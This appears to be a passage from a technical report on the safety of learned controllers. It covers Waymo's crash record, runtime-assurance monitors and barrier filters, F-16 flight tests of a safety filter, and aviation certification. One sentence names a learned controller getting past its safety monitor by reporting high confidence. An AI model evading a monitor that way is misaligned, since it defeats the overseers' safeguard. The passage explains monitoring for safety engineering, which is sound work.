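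IIHS president David Harkey concludes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". No current proof supports a comparable claim. A proof would face the difficulty with camera images described earlier and would also need a model of how other road users behave. Cars in service encounter real images and real road users, but their crash rate is an average over the situations they happened to encounter and does not identify those in which the system fails.

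### Deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result. Figures from Teoh and colleagues allow a rough check. On the city roads they studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would be about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's three serious crashes include any fatal ones it has confirmed from police reports. If one of them was fatal, that would be strong evidence of a lower rate, since a fleet with the human rate would have one or fewer fatal crashes only 2% of the time. If all three were fatal, the evidence would be weak, since such a fleet would have three or fewer 15% of the time.

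NBC Bay Area described a collision between several vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash to involve a driverless car. (The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver.) *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, August 2026) reports that another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo car. Crash statistics that ignore fault count such cases for both robotaxis and human drivers. This avoids disputes about blame, but with so few deaths, a single crash that no driver could have prevented can change the result.

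### School buses

In September 2025 a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car illegally passing a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The Austin school district listed 19 such cases in the 2025–26 school year in a letter described by The Robot Report. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to correct the software, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

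Waymo's record shows no serious-injury crashes in Austin or Atlanta. However, crash statistics do not include a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, even if it would have hit a child who stepped out. The rule against passing is simple, and a test could check it if it included the right situations. The failure also recurred because cars running the same software share its faults. Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, but a fault shared across a fleet can cause many crashes at once if conditions change. Confidence intervals that treat crashes as independent do not account for this.

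Crash statistics leave out other harms too. eWeek reports protests in San Francisco after robotaxis killed animals. Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car's behaviour contributed. Waymo says it excludes them because police data do not list untouched vehicles either. This keeps the comparison fair, but it would miss a crash between two other cars caused by a Waymo car braking suddenly.

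Teoh and colleagues warn that more traffic could also offset part of the benefit. With an 82% lower injury-crash rate, robotaxis could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replace before injury crashes increased. Robotaxi trips that replace train rides add crashes from the start because they don't replace any human driving.

### A driving system that keeps changing

Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware versions. The company argues that separating them by version would leave too few crashes in each group, and that researchers also pool different manufacturers' systems when they study automatic braking. The pooled data can show what effect the service has had so far, but they are less useful for deciding whether the current version is safe.

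Suppose a new release doubles the rate of injury crashes and goes into every car. After four weeks and 16 million miles, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would have slipped only from 82% to 81%. Tracking the new release separately would show about 21 injury crashes instead of the 11 expected at the old rate, which is enough to raise an alarm. Serious crashes are so rare that detecting a doubling in their rate would take about 700 million miles, or more than three years at the current pace, and the software would have changed again long before then.

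The human benchmark also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that US traffic deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer.

In July 2026 Waymo announced that it was testing its sixth-generation system on a new model of car and preparing for driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. There is some evidence that its performance carries over between cities. Across the five cities in its record, injury-crash rates for human drivers range from 1.95 to 6.71 per million miles, while Waymo's range from 0.52 to 0.86. However, its cars drive in mapped areas, the comparison covers only surface streets, and none of the five cities has much snow.

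Denver gets snow. At Atlanta's human rate of serious crashes, a fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it has a lower rate. If 5% of its miles were in snow, it would have to drive about 270 million miles in total to reach 14 million in snow, and 270 million miles is as much as Waymo's entire record to date. The comparison would also require a human crash rate for snow, but the mileage data behind Waymo's benchmark are annual averages that do not separate snowy days from dry ones.

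## Combining proof and testing: runtime protection and safety cases

Serious failures are too rare for a service record to show quickly whether a system is safe, and most learned controllers are too complex to prove safe. Runtime assurance avoids part of both problems. Engineers leave the learned controller unproved and place a simpler component between it and the actuators to check each command and override dangerous ones. If this component works, the machine stays within its limits whatever the learned controller does.

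### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design, Simplex, dates from the 1990s. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without any guarantee, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on plants where a failure would be dangerous.

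Before each command takes effect, the monitor predicts the next state. If the fallback could still recover from there, the command goes through. Otherwise the fallback acts. In the one-state example with a = 1.2, let the fallback be u = −clip(x), and suppose a verifier has certified it for every state within 4 of the target. The monitor then accepts a command u, between −1 and 1, if

|1.2x + u| ≤ 4

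At x = 2, a full push away from the target moves the state to 3.4, so the monitor accepts it. At x = 3, the same push would move the state to 4.6, so the fallback takes over and moves it to 2.6 instead. The fallback always keeps the state within the region, because even at the edge it moves the state from 4 to 3.8. Every step therefore ends within 4 of the target, and the argument requires no facts about the learned controller. To allow for disturbances of up to 0.2, the monitor checks against 3.8 instead of 4, a limit the fallback can still meet.

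The drawback is that the learned controller can go only where someone has proved that the fallback can recover, so a conservative proof restricts it more than safety requires. If the verifier had certified only states within 2 of the target, the monitor would block any task that needs a state 3 away, even though the fallback can recover from states up to 5 away.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to loosen this limit in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. A fallback's region depends on conditions. In the one-state example, if a is known to be at most 1.2 for now, the monitor can allow states up to almost 5, instead of the 3.33 that is safe for every a up to 1.3. For the group's delivery robot, which must stay within 1 metre of its path, the region depends on how sharply the path bends. They compute a region for each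 narrow range of curvature in advance, and the monitor uses only the regions for the bends ahead. They also certify several fallbacks with different speeds and steering settings, and the monitor accepts a command if any one of them could recover.

In their tests with injected faults, the robot stayed within its limit, and the monitor also protected it while a network trained by imitation was driving. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, less than a tenth of the time between commands. However, the proof can stop applying if the path's curvature changes during a recovery. Even when a state lies in both the region for left bends and the region for right bends, a recovery from it on a left bend can pass through states outside the right-bend region. If the path turns right while the robot is in one of those states, no proof covers the rest of the run.

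### Barrier functions and safety filters

Simplex replaces a rejected command completely. A safety filter based on a control barrier function changes it only as much as necessary. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive at every safe state and negative elsewhere. The filter then requires

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h is large, so it may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so the state cannot cross. With α(h) = h, for example, h can shrink at most exponentially and never becomes negative.

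The rate dh/dt depends on the action u, so the condition defines a set of permitted actions. The filter picks the one closest to the command u′ that the learned controller proposes:

minimise |u − u′|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

If the action enters the plant's equations linearly, this is a small quadratic program, which computers can solve at every control step.

A continuous version of the one-state plant is

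rate of x = 0.2x + u, with u between −1 and 1

To keep x at or below 4, take h = 4 − x and α(h) = h. The condition becomes u ≤ 4 − 1.2x. For positive states, this is the same check the Simplex monitor uses, but the filter changes the input less. If the learned controller proposes u = 1 at x = 3, Simplex substitutes −1 and the filter substitutes 0.4. Below x = 2.5, the filter changes nothing.

Finding a valid h is the hard part. Suppose the designer sets the boundary at 6 instead of 4. The condition is now u ≤ 6 − 1.2x, and the filter can satisfy it until x reaches 5.83. But this actuator cannot bring the state back once x exceeds 5, so the filter runs out of permitted actions only after recovery has become impossible. Jäger and colleagues call this problem infeasibility and list it among the weaknesses of barrier filters, along with chattering, where small fluctuations near the boundary switch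 the constraint on and off and wear out the actuators.

### Flight tests on an F-16

The most demanding test of these ideas so far took place at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024, when Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). To their knowledge, this was the first use of a barrier-function method on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

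Guardrails uses barrier-function theory but not the small optimisation. It repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state and records the smallest margin to any limit along the way. While that margin is positive, the aircraft can still turn away safely. The filter then blends two commands:

u = (1 − λ)·(pilot's command) + λ·(backup command), with λ = e^(−β·margin)

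When the aircraft is far from every limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has nearly full control. If the margin falls to zero, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. The constant β sets how early the filter intervenes. With this approach, the designer gets a valid boundary without having to find a formula for h, and avoids computing the gradients that a quadratic program would need for a model with eight state variables.

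The tests covered 14 test points in five flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits, in one test repeatedly for ten minutes.

| Limit | Setting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the aircraft and pilot | 0.2 to 4 g | Measured load went over by fractions of a g |
| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 feet | No violation, but the aircraft bobbed up and down near the limit |
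| Geofence | A boundary on the map | No violation |

Guardrails also enforced these limits together. In one run, it banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to keep it parallel to the geofence while the pilot tried to roll towards the fence.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, so they treat the excess load as minor. It occurred because the filter capped only the commanded load, at 4 g. That is enough in a model where the actual load follows the command with a smooth lag, but the real actuators are more complicated and overshot. A wider margin would fix this, though the proof could not have shown that one was needed, because the error was in the model.

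If we treated the 14 successes as independent random trials, they would show only that the filter fails in fewer than about 19% of such tests. They are more informative than that because the pilot deliberately attacked the filter, much as a falsifier searches for failures. But the filter supervised a human pilot, not a learned controller. The proof covers any source of commands, but its model leaves out fast actuator behaviour. A network could excite that behaviour because it can change its commands faster than a human hand can.

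### What the guarantee still depends on

With runtime protection, the safety proof depends on the rest of the system instead of the learned controller, most obviously on the plant model. A region certified for a = 1.2 can include states from which the system cannot recover if the real a is 1.3. The Guardrails model treats the aircraft as a point mass and omits wind and changes in airspeed. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest additional limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

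Actuator limits matter in the same way. If a weak battery reduces the actuator's maximum in the one-state system from 1 to 0.7, the boundary of the recoverable states shrinks from 5 to 3.5, and a monitor that still uses the old boundary will switch too late.

The fallback must also work from every state in which the monitor might switch to it. The backup turn on the F-16 assumes that the aircraft is upright, so the proof does not cover a switch during inverted flight. Delays also matter because the state keeps changing while the monitor computes. In work by Jäger and colleagues, the monitor needed to predict only one step ahead when the robot followed their equations exactly. For a robot with realistic dynamics, they used a detailed simulator to find how far ahead the monitor had to predict and then checked the result on the real robot, so part of the evidence for their monitor comes from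 tests.

Nesti and colleagues address a more basic risk, that the software running the network might freeze, respond late or come under attack. They run the network and the monitor in two isolated partitions of one chip, so the monitor keeps working if the network's software fails, and it treats a late command like a dangerous one. They built two prototypes with this architecture. For a pendulum, the monitor uses a region certified with a Lyapunov function. For a rover with a camera and a laser scanner, no set of equations covered all the hazards, so they set limits on speed and distance to obstacles by hand, without proving them safe.

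### When the monitor cannot see the whole state

A monitor needs to know the state it is protecting, and sensors may not reveal it. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on any monitor in this position in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. Take two situations that produce similar sensor readings, and a command that is safe in one and unsafe in the other. Let α be the probability that the monitor accepts the command in the unsafe situation, and β the probability that it rejects it in the safe one. (This α is unrelated to the function in the barrier condition.) Then

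α + β + δ ≥ 1

The quantity δ measures how well the sensors separate the two situations. It is the largest difference between the situations in the probability of any set of readings, so it is 0 if the readings are statistically identical and 1 if they always distinguish the two. The monitor accepts with probability 1 − β in the safe situation. Because its decision depends only on the readings, its probability of accepting can be at most δ lower in the unsafe situation, so α is at least 1 − β − δ.

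In the one-state example with the boundary at 4, suppose the state is either 2.4 or 2.8 and the learned controller proposes u = 1. The next state would be 3.88, which is safe, or 4.36, which is not. If the sensor has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.5, δ is 0.31. A monitor that may accept the command at most 1% of the time when it is unsafe must reject it at least 68% of the time when it is safe. With a single reading, the best possible monitor rejects the command 94% of the time when it is safe, so the rate of false rejections can be well above the theorem's minimum.

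More readings help if their errors are independent, but not if two situations always look the same to the sensors, like the icy and wet roads mentioned earlier. The monitor can then choose only commands that are safe in both situations. In the example, u = 0 is safe because it leads to either 2.88 or 3.36, both of which are acceptable. If no such command exists, the fallback has to take over, unless the designer has proved that the dangerous situation cannot arise.

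Wan and colleagues also point out a common mistake in monitors that test each proposed command separately. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of accepting an unsafe command, and the learned controller keeps proposing alternatives until one passes. If the errors are independent and all the proposals are unsafe, the monitor has a 40% chance of accepting one within ten attempts and a 92% chance within fifty. Computing the whole set of permitted commands from the sensor readings first avoids this problem, because the number of attempts then makes no difference. A similar error can occur in the state estimate. If each of 13 state variables lies within its own 95% interval and the errors are independent, all 13 lie within their intervals at the same time only 51% of the time.

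### Proved safety, tested performance

If the monitor computes its set of permitted commands without any randomness, Wan and colleagues' main theorem gives

probability of a violation ≤ Γ + η

where Γ is the probability that the true state ever leaves the range the monitor considers possible, and η is the risk left over from the design-time proof. Neither term depends on the learned controller. The bound holds even if someone replaces the controller in the middle of a run, provided that it has no other route to the actuators and cannot talk its way past the check, for example by reporting high confidence.

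The same theorem guarantees that the system stays in its safe region, but not that it does its job. For example, a learned controller behind the one-state Simplex monitor might always propose u = 1. If it starts at the target, the state goes to 1, 2.2 and 3.64 before the fallback pulls it back. From then on the state keeps moving between 2 and 4, inside the safe region but away from the target. The controller u = −x, behind the same monitor and with the same proof, goes straight to the target and never triggers the fallback.

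Users can find out which of these they have only by testing, but the tests can be far smaller than those for safety. As the earlier table of test numbers shows, 29 successful runs are enough to claim that a machine completes its task more than 90% of the time, whereas testing cannot feasibly demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Testers need to run the system with the filter on, because a success rate measured without it may not carry over. Each intervention can move the machine into states that were rare in the learned controller's training.

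### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers split the overall claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support directly. For a delivery drone with a safety filter, the claim that it stays inside its permitted area might break down like this:

| Claim | Main evidence |
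|---|---|
| The filter keeps the modelled drone inside, if all errors stay within stated limits | Proof |
| The installed software computes the filter correctly and on time | Code verification, timing tests |
| The real drone departs from the model by less than the limit | Flight tests |
| The position estimate is off by less than the limit | Sensor tests, statistical bounds |
| Conditions in service resemble those of the tests | Service data |

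The overall claim is only as strong as the weakest row. Suppose neither the model error nor the position error exceeded its limit in 3,000 test flights. At 95% confidence, each error then exceeds its limit in fewer than 0.1% of flights, so one or the other could still do so in up to 0.2%. A perfect proof in the top row does not lower that figure. To claim one failure in a billion hours, the engineers would need evidence about the assumptions that is as hard to collect as evidence about accidents.

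Still, these rows are easier to test than the overall claim, because each flight provides a measurement of how large the errors were, not just a record of whether there was an accident. If the errors begin to reach 80% of the limit, the operator has a warning before anything goes wrong. Operators can get the same kind of warning from service data by recording how often the filter intervenes.

This division also helps when the software changes, which makes Waymo's pooled record hard to interpret. Wan and colleagues conclude that engineers can retrain or replace the learned controller without repeating the safety argument, provided the limits on sensor error hold for any controller. Limits measured with one controller may not hold for another, because the new controller will take the machine to different places.

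In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a similar combination for machines that use large language and vision models. In their scheme, proofs supply the constraints that a Simplex monitor enforces, tests calibrate the monitor's thresholds, and failures found in testing go back to the people doing the proofs. This is a research agenda, not a finished method, and they list combining different kinds of evidence as an open challenge.

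### What aviation guidance accepts

Aviation has long experience certifying software, but as of late 2026 it has no final rules for learned components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal in November 2025. It sets general standards for systems that assist or cooperate with people, so it does not cover a learned controller that flies alone. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March and that EASA had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation. Separately, a draft guidance paper from June 2026 covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation for the first time.

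EASA treats formal methods as a possible source of evidence. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 study by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, concluded that formal methods can help to show that a network is stable, robust and behaves as intended, all of which EASA's guidance asks for, but that the tools do not yet scale well enough. The study tested a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for ground maintenance crews, a much easier case than a controller because it involves no feedback loop. It recommends no particular tool. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) confirms that EASA's objectives still lack regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

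A developer can therefore offer a proof, but no rule requires one or specifies how much testing it would replace. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it expects, including verification, robustness testing, a link to the aircraft's safety assessment and monitoring in service. This list resembles the structure of a safety case in which proofs are optional.

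The technical standard that developers would follow is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of aviation's standards, are preparing it as ARP6983 and ED-324. According to a presentation of the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only networks trained by supervised learning and then frozen. That could include a controller trained by imitation but would exclude one trained by reinforcement learning. The presentation does not mention formal methods, and it equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds.

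The draft also excludes the most critical functions. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety, and the draft does not cover levels A and B. Runtime protection might widen its use, since existing practice can assign a component a lower level if an independent component contains its failures. A conventional filter at level A could then contain the failures of a learned controller at level C, although the presentation does not address whether certifiers would accept this.

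The two organisations had planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.
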